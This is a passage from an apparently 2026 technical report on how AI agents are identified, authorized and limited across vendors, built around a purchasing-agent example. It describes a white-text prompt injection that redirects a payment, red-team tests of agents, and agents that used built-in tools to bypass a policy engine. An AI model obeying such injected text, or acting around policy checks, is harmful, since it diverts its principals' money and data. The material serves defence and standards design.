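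A separate draft called AIMS combines existing standards into an architecture for agents, including how to create and retire them. In April 2026 it was an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted, and important parts of its security section were still marked "to do". A common standard could require SPIFFE-style credentials now, but it would have to leave room for what the IETF decides.

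### Client ID Metadata Documents

In OAuth, a program that requests access is called a client, and its developer traditionally registers it by hand with every service it will use. That cannot work for MCP, where any host might connect to any tool server. MCP's early solution was Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program sends its details to the service and automatically receives an identifier. South calls this a critical security flaw because open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Anyone could register a client under vendor A's name and logo.

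A Client ID Metadata Document is a small public file that a program's publisher keeps at a web address, and that address serves as the program's identifier. Suppose vendor A's platform contacts vendor B for the first time and gives such an address. Vendor B fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the address. The file also lists the program's name and the return addresses to which vendor B may send its response. Vendor B shows the purchasing manager which domain is requesting access. If the manager approves, vendor B sends a one-time code to one of the listed return addresses, and vendor A exchanges the code for an access token.

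A stranger can copy vendor A's identifier, since it is public, but vendor B will still send the code to vendor A. The method therefore ties the request to whoever controls vendor A's domain, without any earlier contact between the two companies. (Vendor B does have to fetch a file from an address that a stranger supplied, so it should make sure the address does not lead into its own internal network.)

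Vendor A's identifier does not authenticate a particular instance of its software, because every copy has the same identifier. The problem is worst for programs installed on people's computers. Their return address is usually the computer itself, so a malicious program on the same machine could present vendor A's identifier and collect the code. Vendor A can add a public key to the file and sign its requests with the private key. The signature is good evidence that a request came from vendor A's hosted platform, but it does not show which of the platform's thousands of processes sent it. Signing does not work for installed software if every copy contains the same private key, because any user could extract the key.

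### Registries, owners and shutting an identity off

These methods establish which software is calling, but the retailer also needs to know which agents it has. A registry lists each agent with its configuration, its permissions and the person responsible for it. The Coalition for Secure AI wants every agent to be registered, however low its risk. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, as saying that the government has no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities.

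*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) uses a hypothetical case similar to the shelving purchase to argue for giving an agent a named human sponsor. A team in a hurry gives its procurement agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details, and the evidence is scattered across chat records and tool logs. With a sponsor, someone would have been responsible for the agent's permissions before it started, although that would not have prevented the bad orders. The sponsor has to be a current employee, so when the purchasing manager leaves, the registry should suspend the agent until someone else becomes its sponsor.

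The retailer can pass these changes to other vendors through the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating and removing accounts in other companies' products. When the retailer adds its purchasing agent to the registry, its identity provider (the system that authenticates its users and software and confirms their identities to others) can send vendor B a message to create an account, and later one to deactivate it. South recommends SCIM for managing agents, and Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists it among the standards that NIST is considering for its agent identity project. But SCIM's standard account records were designed for people. Without an agreed format for agents, the retailer may have to register its agent with vendor B as an employee and put the agent's sponsor in the manager field.

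Deactivating an account may not stop an agent immediately. If vendor B's service accepts any correctly signed, unexpired token without looking up the account, an old token works until it expires. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is meant to fix this by letting companies subscribe to signed alerts from each other, for example that an account has been disabled or a credential has changed. Their software can then end the affected sessions immediately. With such an alert, Cloudflare could have learned of the Drift theft up to three days sooner, although the theft would still have happened.

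The framework standardises the alert and lets the recipient decide how to respond. This is understandable, because acting on a false alert could stop a customer's business, but it means vendor B could receive a genuine warning and do nothing for a week. A common standard should therefore set a time limit for responding.

Vendors also need to agree on which identity to block. If vendor B blocks vendor A's client identifier, it cuts off all of vendor A's customers. If it blocks one process's certificate, vendor A's software may start another process with a new certificate. To stop only the retailer's purchasing agent, vendor B needs an identifier for the configured agent, which a metadata document or certificate may not contain.

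### The purchasing agent's first contact with vendor B

If the retailer and both vendors supported all of these methods, the agent's first request for the supply contract could go like this:

1. The retailer registers the purchasing agent, names the purchasing manager as its sponsor, and uses SCIM to create an account for it at vendor B. The account record includes the SPIFFE name that vendor A will use for the agent.
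2. Vendor A starts a separate process for the retailer, and SPIRE gives the process a one-hour certificate.
3. The process connects to vendor B. Each side checks the other's certificate, and vendor B uses the public keys that vendor A has published.
4. Vendor B matches the name in the certificate to the account the retailer created.
5. Vendor B has never dealt with vendor A's platform as an OAuth client, so it fetches the platform's metadata document and checks the return address.
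6. The manager approves access to the contract folder, and vendor B issues an access token that works only with the private key held by this process.

The fourth step would be easy to leave out. The certificate proves that vendor A calls this process "retailer-17/purchasing-agent", but "retailer-17" is vendor A's label. Only the retailer can confirm that the label refers to it and that it wants this agent to read its contracts. Many real connections would skip most of the other steps too, and end with a token that works for anyone who copies it.

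### Does a valid identity say anything about the next action?

An agent can still pass identity checks after it reads a contract containing an instruction, in white text, to pay a thief. Its certificate is still valid, its code still matches its manifest, and its sponsor has not changed. Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the identity systems now being built for agents to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

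It is unclear whether agents need new kinds of identity systems. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that they need systems designed from first principles, because the same model can respond differently to the same input and companies can copy it without limit. NIST takes nearly the opposite view, that established identity standards are the foundation for agents too. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on 27 October, moving from bad practices to design principles.

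NIST has the better case on identity itself. Redesigning an agent's certificate would not make it predict what the agent will do. A passport does not predict its holder's behaviour either, and banks deal with this through spending limits, monitoring and legal liability. Agents do differ from people in important ways, since a line of text can redirect them and they have no money or reputation of their own to lose. These differences are reasons to give agents narrow permissions and a responsible owner.

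The Coalition for Secure AI tries to narrow the gap by adding information about the agent's current task, software version and recent behaviour to its credentials, and rechecking that information before important actions. This could catch an attacker who replaced the approved model with another. It would probably miss the white text, which changes neither the code nor the model. Vendor B would also have to rely on vendor A's account of the agent's behaviour.

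Flanagan argues that services should first decide why they want to identify an agent. To settle who is liable for a bad order, vendor D needs to know which organisation stands behind it. To let an agent read a file, vendor B may need only proof of permission, not the name of the person who gave it. Asking for more than a service needs can harm privacy. Flanagan describes someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. If every service saw the same identifier for that agent, they could combine their records and work out most of this.

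The retailer faces a commercial version of this risk, since vendors B and C could compare records and work out its buying plans. It could use a different identifier with each vendor and keep the list that links the identifiers. But then nobody could trace a disputed order across those vendors' logs without the retailer's help.

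## How can a service limit what an agent may do?

Once vendor B knows that the retailer's purchasing agent is calling, it must decide whether the agent may read the supply contract. If vendor B offers its files over MCP, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, gives the rules. They build on OAuth and divide the work among four parties. The purchasing manager, whose permission the agent needs, is the resource owner. Vendor A's platform is the client. Vendor B's tool server holds the contract and checks tokens. An authorization server, which may be run by vendor B or another company, issues the tokens.

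### From a refusal to the supply contract

Suppose vendor A's platform has never dealt with vendor B. The first request would go like this:

1. The platform asks vendor B's tool server for the contract without a token. The server refuses with error code 401 and gives the address of a small public file. It can also name the scope the platform will need, here "contracts:read".
2. The platform fetches the file, which lists the authorization servers that vendor B trusts. It picks one, fetches that server's description of itself, and records the server's name as the expected issuer.
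3. The platform identifies itself, usually with its Client ID Metadata Document.
4. The platform invents a long random secret and computes its hash. It sends the manager's browser to the authorization server with the hash, the scope and a "resource" parameter, which contains the address of vendor B's tool server.
5. The manager logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the platform with a one-time code and, if it supports this, its own name.
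6. The platform compares that name with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.
7. The platform sends the authorization server the code, the secret and the resource parameter. The server hashes the secret, checks the result against the hash from step 4, and issues an access token.
8. The platform repeats its original request with the token attached. The tool server checks the token and returns the contract. Every later request must include the token too.

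The secret in steps 4 and 7 is part of a technique called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). Someone who intercepts the one-time code has seen at most the hash, and cannot work out the secret from it, so they cannot use the code. MCP clients must use PKCE and must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for it. PKCE protects only the code, so anyone who steals the token after step 7 can use it without the secret.

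The name check in step 6 prevents a mix-up attack. Vendor A's platform deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them may try to make the platform send it a code that vendor B's honest server issued. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this attack is more common where one client connects to many servers, as in MCP. The July rules still leave a gap, because the client proceeds if an authorization server neither sends its name nor advertises that it does. The protocol's maintainers expect to make sending the name compulsory in a later version. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of July's six changes to authorization is a new idea. That should help adoption, because companies' identity software already handles most of them.

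### Why a token should work at only one vendor

The resource parameter fixes the token's audience. Without it, several vendors that trust the same login service might all accept the same token. A dishonest operator of one tool server could then use a token received from an agent to read the retailer's files at vendor B. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this kind of confusion as the most common way attackers exploit such systems in production.

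Clients must always send the parameter, and tool servers must reject tokens not meant for them. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that this protection depends on the authorization server, which may not support the parameter. Vendor B would then need another way to confirm that a token was meant for it.

Vendor B's tool server also must not forward the token to other services. If it keeps its files with a storage company, it must get a separate token for that company. Otherwise, any service that received the forwarded token could use it to access vendor B's server.

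MCP leaves the token's format to the authorization server. Many use a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields. A token for the shelving purchase might contain these:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Vendor B's authorization server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | The purchasing manager's account number | Whose permission the agent is using |
| `client_id` | Vendor A's metadata document | Which platform requested the token |
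| `aud` | Vendor B's tool server | The only service that should accept it |
| `scope` | `contracts:read` | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | 14:30 today | When the token stops working |
| `jti` | A serial number | Which token this is, for the logs |

No field mentions shelving. This token lets the agent read every contract the manager can read, for any reason, until 14:30.

### Asking for more permission

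If the agent later tries to save a note beside the contract, vendor B's tool server should refuse with error code 403 and name the missing scope, perhaps "contracts:write". The platform can then ask the manager for consent again, which MCP calls step-up authorization. This is better than requesting every permission at the start, and it leaves a record of when the agent's access grew.

The agent's access seldom shrinks again, though. Under MCP, clients should request the new scope together with all the scopes they requested earlier, so that they do not lose permissions they still need. After a long task, the agent may hold a token that covers everything it needed along the way. The client may also request too much access at the start. If vendor B's refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope listed in vendor B's public file. This list is meant to be short, but vendor B writes it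 and could make it long.

The specification distinguishes between what software must do and what it should do:

| Step | Who does it | Status in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Offering authorization at all | Tool server | Optional |
| Publishing the trusted authorization servers | Tool server | Mandatory |
| PKCE | Client | Mandatory |
| Naming the tool server in the resource parameter | Client | Mandatory |
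| Sending the issuer's name | Authorization server | Recommended |
| Checking the issuer's name | Client | Mandatory if the server sends it or advertises it |
| Checking the token's audience | Tool server | Mandatory |
| Forwarding the client's token | Tool server | Forbidden |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Authorization server | Recommended |
| Naming the missing scope in a refusal | Tool server | Recommended |

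The first row undermines the others, because a vendor can offer an MCP tool server with no authorization and still follow the protocol. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites an audit that found at least 492 MCP servers in production without authentication or encryption. The rules also apply only to connections over the web. A tool server that runs on the manager's laptop and talks directly to the host is supposed to take its credentials from the laptop's settings, where people often leave static keys. A common standard would have to require authorization for any tool that reads private data or changes anything.

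### Letting the retailer approve connections

In the flow above, each employee decides which tool servers to connect. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets the company decide instead. An administrator at the retailer lists vendor B's tool server in the retailer's identity provider and chooses which groups of employees may use it.

When the manager logs in to vendor A's platform with a company account, the identity provider gives the platform a signed statement of who has logged in. The platform sends this statement back and asks for access to vendor B. The identity provider checks the retailer's policy and, if the policy allows the connection, issues a second signed statement, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), addressed to vendor B's authorization server. That server checks the ID-JAG's signature, audience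 and expiry date, then exchanges it for an ordinary access token without showing the manager a consent screen.

The extension now has stable status in the Model Context Protocol. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and Atlassian, Figma and Linear are among the vendors that accept it. It is still opt-in for everyone involved.

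This fixes a weakness for the retailer. At Vercel, one employee could give an outside AI product "Allow All" access to a work account. If Vercel had required central approval and banned employees from making their own connections, an administrator would have had to approve that access. However, an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can open many vendors' systems at once.

Removing an employee's access at the identity provider probably blocks only new tokens, although the extension's documentation says the removal takes effect immediately. Vendor B's authorization server issues the access tokens, and Atlassian presents this control as an advantage of the design. A token that vendor B issued just before the removal may therefore keep working until it expires. The identity provider also decides by group and role. It can approve a connection to vendor D's payment service for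 all buyers, but it gets no information about individual payments.

### Tokens tied to a key

The token in step 8 is a bearer token, like those stolen from Drift, so anyone who holds it can use it. DPoP ties the token to a private key.

The platform creates a pair of keys before it requests a token, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each call, the platform signs a new proof containing the public key, the type and address of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. Vendor B checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the proof is recent and matches this request. It can also record each proof's number and reject repeats. With these checks, a thief who copies the token and an old proof can do little with them.

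DPoP does not sign the contents of the request, such as the amount of a payment. More importantly, it does not stop a legitimate platform from sending the wrong request. In the white-text attack, vendor A's software would sign a valid proof for the payment to the thief.

### Permission for one payment

A scope such as "payments:create" is too coarse for the purchase because it doesn't restrict the payee. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes how limits disappear this way. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service could check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

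Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can keep such details. Instead of a scope, the client sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For the shelving purchase it might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "max_amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "4900.00"},
  "payee_account": "0044-7712",
  "order": "SH-2071"
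}]
```

The manager can see the payee and amount before approving, and vendor D can compare the approved details with the payment itself. If the manager approves the supplier's usual account before the agent opens the contract, the attack fails, because vendor D will not pay a different account under this permission. But if the platform requests permission after the agent has read the white text, the request will contain the thief's account, and the manager will have to notice that it is the wrong one.

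The extension standardises the container but lets each type of request have its own fields. Two payment companies could therefore use different names for the payee, and vendor A would have to support both. A common standard would need agreed fields at least for frequent actions such as payments, file access and sending messages. The July MCP specification does not include DPoP or Rich Authorization Requests in its list of standards that its core authorization rules build on.

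### Checking each action with a policy engine

Even a precise token records an earlier decision. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth captures a person's consent once, while an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. A policy engine checks again when the agent acts. It is ordinary software, separate from the model, that applies fixed rules to each proposed call and its arguments. The same call and arguments always get the same answer, however persuasive the text the model read.

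Companies usually split this work between an enforcement point, which intercepts the call, and a decision point, which applies the rules. AuthZEN, a project of the OpenID Foundation, defined a shared way for the two to communicate, so a company can buy them from different vendors. OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that members approved the specification in January, with 81 in favour, one against and 25 abstaining.

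An AuthZEN question has four main parts. Vendor D could send these before the shelving payment:

- **Subject:** the purchasing manager
- **Action:** "create_payment"
- **Resource:** the supplier's account
- **Context:** the purchasing agent's identifier, the amount and the order number

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a mapping called COAZ, which an MCP tool's definition can include to specify which argument of a tool call goes into which part of the authorization request. In the example from OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, a call to look up a customer becomes a request to check whether Alice may use that tool on customer 12345, with the agent and a case number as context. The AuthZEN group adopted COAZ as a working draft in June 2026, along with a draft for actions that somebody must approve before the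 engine can allow them (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Under IETF's *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026), a draft from September, the engine would receive the same kind of request before an authorization server issues a token.

AuthZEN standardises the question and the form of the answer, but each company sets its own rules for deciding the answer. AuthZEN also cannot ensure that the arguments are true. The order number in the example comes from the model, which may have made it up or copied it from the white text, so the engine has to look up the order in the retailer's records and compare the payee with a list the supplier cannot edit.

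The engine could run at vendor D, the only place every payment has to pass through, or at the retailer, which has the supplier list. With a shared interface, vendor D could intercept the payment and request a decision from the retailer's engine. That would suit large purchases, but payments would stop whenever the retailer's engine was offline.

In the July version of MCP, each request now names its tool in a header, so a gateway can block all payments without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To check the payee, the gateway still has to read the arguments.

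Total spending is harder to limit than single payments, as with the three 4,000-dollar orders that each pass vendor D's check. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking how much of a shared budget remains and reserving the amount in one indivisible step, so that two purchases cannot both be charged to the same remaining funds. Payments that time out are also difficult to handle because they may have gone through. Conventional software repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the payment service can detect the duplicate. An agent might instead split the order or use another tool, and the service would then treat the request as a new purchase.

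### What the 2026 tests measured

Uchibeke's paper and Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026) both report tests in which a strict policy stopped every attack. Each author built the system being tested, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops Uchibeke's system. The headline results are less impressive than they look, but some smaller findings are useful.

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport, a signed file listing an agent's permitted actions and limits. Software at vendor A's end of the chain would compare every tool call with this file and block anything not on it. In the test, members of the public tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. The test recorded 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

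At the easiest level, the policy allowed almost any transfer, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In 202 of the attempts, the model never requested a transfer, so some of the protection came from the model. At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed, but Uchibeke describes the policy there as having "zero capabilities" and a limit of zero dollars, which would block legitimate payments too. Elsewhere the paper says this level allowed transfers to listed recipients, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of zero. The participants also chose their own levels, and the paper does not report how many legitimate payments the strict policy would have blocked. The test does show that people could often persuade the model and that persuading it did not change the policy.

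Kodathala's system keeps the rules on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The main test gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, each run five times at different randomness settings. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Fable 5 refused all eight, but others refused as few as three, and the most expensive model refused four. With the policy check in place, none of the attacks succeeded. Kodathala concedes that this follows from the rules, which denied the dangerous tools to the person making the request. The models' uneven results are a better reason to have a check outside them.

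Another test used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which text is planted to divert an agent from its work, much as in the shelving attack. The policy allowed payments only to known payees and blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker. However, no attack had succeeded against either of the two models tested without the policy, so the policy had little room to improve the result. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. A drop that large from one blocked payment suggests that the test had only about five ordinary tasks, so the percentage means little. But the retailer would face the same problem, because its first order from a new supplier looks much like a payment to a thief, and someone has to approve it.

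Kodathala also found that when two agent platforms kept their built-in tools for files, the web and system commands, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without contacting the policy engine. The remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the policy engine's side, so that the built-in tools have no credentials to log in with. In the shelving purchase, vendor D could also refuse any payment that arrived without an approved decision.

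A policy also depends on reliably identifying who is making a request. Kodathala compared the full system, in which users sign each message, with a simplified policy that checked only the arguments of each call. Of nine attacks based on an earlier study of misled agents, the full system blocked all nine and the simplified policy blocked four. The five it missed involved people pretending to be the agent's owner. Kodathala wrote the simplified policy, so this is weak evidence against any particular rival. Signed messages would not stop the white text either, because the agent reads the contract while working for the real manager.

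Permission checks should be fast enough to be practical. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a decision made in the cloud, excluding the network trip. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision made locally, in a test where the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

### People who approve without reading

Step-up requests and new payees both need a person's approval. NIST warns that people who receive many of these requests start clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one. NIST offers no measurements for agents, but the comparison is reasonable, and a busy agent could produce dozens of prompts with no attacker involved. Approving without thinking is arguably worse than having no approval step, because the log will record that the manager agreed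 to the payment.

The best response is to ask the user less often and about more important things. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, grouping related actions into one request, and interrupting the user mainly when the agent needs permission it doesn't already have. The purchasing manager could approve a supplier, an account and a maximum price once. The agent could then read the contract, get a quote and place the order without asking again. It would ask if the bank account changed. NIST mentions a similar idea, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance.

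If the model writes the confirmation prompt, it may repeat to the manager the thief's story that the supplier has changed banks. Vendor D can write a better prompt from its own records, such as "This is your first payment to this account". MCP now lets a tool server pause a call to request confirmation in this way, but only while it is handling a request from the client, which prevents unsolicited prompts.

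But the manager's answer returns through vendor A's software, so vendor D cannot tell from the answer alone whether a person clicked "yes" or the software filled it in. For large payments, it would be safer for vendor D to ask the manager in its own app, as many banks do, though the manager would then have one more app to check.

### Harm within the permitted limits

A reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. Uchibeke and Kodathala both acknowledge that their own systems have this limit. For example, white text in the contract could tell the agent to order the largest permitted quantity from the genuine supplier, or to include a competitor's prices in its message to vendor C. The agent is allowed to place orders and send messages, so both actions would pass the basic checks.

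Controlling where information goes after the agent reads it can prevent some of this harm. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system that separates planning from the handling of data and tracks which source each value came from. A rule could then keep contract prices out of any message to vendor C. Another rule could block a payment if the account number came from the contract, whatever reason the model gave. This tracking depends on software labelling the data correctly, and the labels are easily lost when the data passes to another company's system.

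Zhou and Zhang also argue that choosing a plan comes before choosing permissions. Even the narrowest permission that a careless plan needs can be much broader than the task requires. If the agent can compare contracts on the retailer's own systems, for example, it does not need permission to send them to an outside analysis service, even if that service is a little faster.

Some mistakes would get past all of these controls. The agent might order forty shelves for a store that needs four, from the right supplier, at the agreed price and within the spending limit. A rule on quantity would stop this, but somebody at the retailer would have to think of it first.

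## What happens to permissions when one agent passes work to another?

Suppose the purchasing agent starts two helpers, or sub-agents, one to buy the shelves and the other to buy the brackets. Both have to pay through vendor D, using permission that the purchasing manager gave the purchasing agent and the agent passed on to them. A sequence like this, in which people, agents and services pass permission from one to the next, is called a delegation chain.

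### Acting as the manager or for the manager

The shelving sub-agent could access vendor D through impersonation or delegation, both defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. Under impersonation, the sub-agent's token names only the manager, so vendor D cannot tell the two agents apart. It therefore cannot set stricter rules for the sub-agent than for the manager, or block one without blocking the other. The token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, so the sub-agent need not receive all of the manager's access. A delegation token names both the manager, whose rights are in use, and the sub-agent, which is using them.

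South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users (impersonation) and recommends delegation instead. People probably use impersonation because it is convenient. Vendor D already has an account for the manager but may have none for a sub-agent that exists for two minutes.

### Token exchange

OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. Vendor A's platform could use it to get a token for the shelving sub-agent:

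1. The platform sends an authorization server the manager's token, which shows whose rights are in use.
2. It adds a second token that identifies the shelving sub-agent, and names the service and scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its own policy. The manager's token may also contain a "may_act" field that names who may act for the manager.
4. The server issues a new token for vendor D.

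The new token could contain these fields:

```
"aud": "vendor-d-payments",
"sub": "purchasing-manager",
"scope": "payments:create",
"act": {
  "sub": "shelving-sub-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. A longer chain has more layers.

The second token is optional, and a platform that leaves it out gets an impersonation token. Under the standard, vendor D must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors, named in the token's inner layers, as "informational only". So even if vendor D learns that an attacker controls the purchasing agent, it cannot refuse the payment on the ground that an inner layer names that agent. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, and *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga,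 2026) points out that recording a chain is different from narrowing it.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one handover well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains. Several drafts from 2026 address this gap. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe actors, because existing specifications describe them in different ways. Another draft submitted to the IETF sets out six ways to preserve a chain across exchanges. They differ in how much of the chain is visible to each service and whether the chain is verified or merely declared. Offering a choice can help protect privacy, since a full chain could show vendor D which other companies' agents took part in the purchase. But vendors that chose different methods might be unable to check each other's chains.

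### Transaction tokens

Vendor D's payment service probably consists of several programs, such as a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger. If the gateway passed the sub-agent's access token to all of them, an attacker who broke into any one of them could steal a token that also works from outside the service.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a replacement for the access token inside one trust domain, such as vendor D's own systems. The gateway exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which is a signed record of a single transaction. The record identifies the person behind the transaction, its purpose, and details that must stay fixed, such as the payee and amount. Each program checks the signature and expiry time, then passes the token on unchanged. An attacker who controls the fraud check cannot raise the amount without invalidating the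 signature. The attacker could still reuse a stolen token, so these tokens should last minutes at most. A program can also refuse a transaction number it has seen before.

This was still a draft in July 2026, in its twelfth version. The IETF's OAuth group had set a deadline of 10 April for last-call comments on an earlier version.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adapting the design by replacing the token at every handover between agents while keeping the original user and actor fixed. This is awkward because Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacing transaction tokens can defeat the tokens' main purpose, and they allow it only if the new token permits no more than the old one.

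### Narrowing permission at each step

This restriction is an example of attenuation, the rule that each step in a delegation chain may keep or narrow permissions but never widen them. If P₀ is the set of everything the manager may do, P₁ what the purchasing agent may do, and P₂ what the sub-agent may do, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, where ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to".

| Holder | Payees | Total limit | Valid until |
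|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | All approved suppliers | $20,000 | 31 December |
| Purchasing agent | Three shelving suppliers | $5,000 | 18:00 today |
| Shelving sub-agent | One of the three | $5,000 | 14:30 today |

*Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) adds that nobody in the chain may drop a condition. If the sub-agent's credential had no entry for payees, it would permit payments to anyone.

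With token exchange, the platform has to contact an authorization server for every new sub-agent. Some credentials let the holder narrow them offline. The best-known design is the macaroon, which relies on a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute:

1. Vendor D creates a serial number, computes its hash with a secret key, and gives both the number and the hash to the purchasing agent.
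2. The purchasing agent adds a condition, such as "pay only account 0044-7712". It uses the old hash as the key to compute a new hash of this condition.
3. It gives the sub-agent the serial number, the condition and the new hash, but not the old hash.
4. When the sub-agent wants to pay, vendor D starts from its secret key, repeats the calculations and compares the result with the sub-agent's hash. It then checks that the payment meets every condition.

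The sub-agent can add conditions in the same way. It cannot remove the first condition, because that would require the old hash, which it never received. However, only someone with vendor D's secret key can check a macaroon. Later designs, such as Biscuit, use public-key signatures so that other companies can check the tokens too. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a version for agents called Attenuating Authorization Tokens, in which a holder can restrict the tools, their arguments, the lifetime and the number of further handovers.

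The hashes do not check whether the first grant was sensible. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that matches permissions to a task by meaning and then issues macaroons. If CAPMAS grants too broad a permission at the start, the macaroon only stops later holders from broadening it further.

Software also has to determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for amounts and dates. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a 2026 design for systems of many agents, gives the example that reading customer case 123 is narrower than reading all support records. A program cannot determine this by comparing the two names. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agent delegation, leaves each field of business to define this ordering.

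### Two valid tokens and 10,000 dollars

Suppose the purchasing agent may spend 5,000 dollars in total. It does not know what the shelves and brackets will cost, so it gives each sub-agent a token with the full 5,000-dollar limit. Both tokens satisfy the attenuation rule, since neither limit is higher than the purchasing agent's. Vendor D adds up the payments under each token, so neither sub-agent can exceed its limit by placing several small orders.

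The shelving and brackets sub-agents each spend 5,000 dollars, for a total of 10,000, and every check passes. If the purchasing agent kept its own token, it could spend another 5,000. Lowering each sub-agent's limit to 4,000 would still let the pair spend 8,000.

Attenuation fails here because it checks each token only against its parent, not against its siblings. That is enough for permission to read a contract, which two agents can share without using it up, but not for a budget, which shrinks as each agent spends. Zhu and Wang find the same gap in AIP, a proposal for carrying identity and narrowed permissions across MCP and A2A. Its budget field caps each token separately and leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. They also cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

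Muruaga makes each sub-agent inherit the amount already spent by the agents above it in the chain. If the purchasing agent had spent 1,000 dollars of a 5,000-dollar budget, both sub-agents would start with 4,000 left. This stops an agent from resetting its budget by delegating. But two sub-agents that start at the same time could still spend 8,000 dollars between them unless they also update a shared record.

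Two arrangements do cap the total:

| Arrangement | Shelving sub-agent | Brackets sub-agent | Most they can spend together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied limit | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Shared counter | Whatever is left of $5,000 | Whatever is left of $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Split budget | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

With a shared counter, every payment first reserves money from a single balance. If the shelves cost 3,400 dollars, 1,600 remains for brackets, and the counter rejects an order for 1,800. No payment can be made when the counter is unreachable. If the sub-agents pay through different companies, all of those companies must use the counter, and whoever runs it sees all the spending.

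Sub-agents with a split budget don't need to contact each other, so each can keep working when the other is unreachable. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) requires that the parent's share and its children's shares add up to no more than the parent had left. The drawback is that money can sit unused. The shelving sub-agent can no longer buy the 3,400-dollar shelves, even if the brackets cost only 500 dollars. The problem grows as more sub-agents split the budget, since ten equal shares would be only 500 dollars each.

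Zhu and Wang prove that, in any design, two groups of agents that lose their connection to each other cannot both keep spending the same unallocated money without risking an overspend. The system must either divide the money beforehand or make one group wait. For the retailer, a counter at vendor D is the better choice as long as all payments go through vendor D, because vendor D has to be online to make a payment anyway.

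*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, uses both methods. It reserves a sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also deducts each payment from the parent's budget. A person must sign the certificate and policy of every new sub-agent. This is a strong safeguard when there are only a few sub-agents, but signing for dozens would be tedious.

### Payments that finish late

Even a split budget fails if the software returns unspent money too early. Zhu and Wang describe a sequence that would go like this in the shelving purchase:

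1. The purchasing agent gives each sub-agent 2,500 dollars.
2. The brackets sub-agent spends its share.
3. The shelving sub-agent sends vendor D a payment for 2,500 dollars, but the reply gets lost.
4. Vendor A's platform assumes the payment failed and returns the money to the purchasing agent, which gives it to the brackets sub-agent.
5. The brackets sub-agent spends this money too.
6. The shelving payment, which was only slow, goes through.

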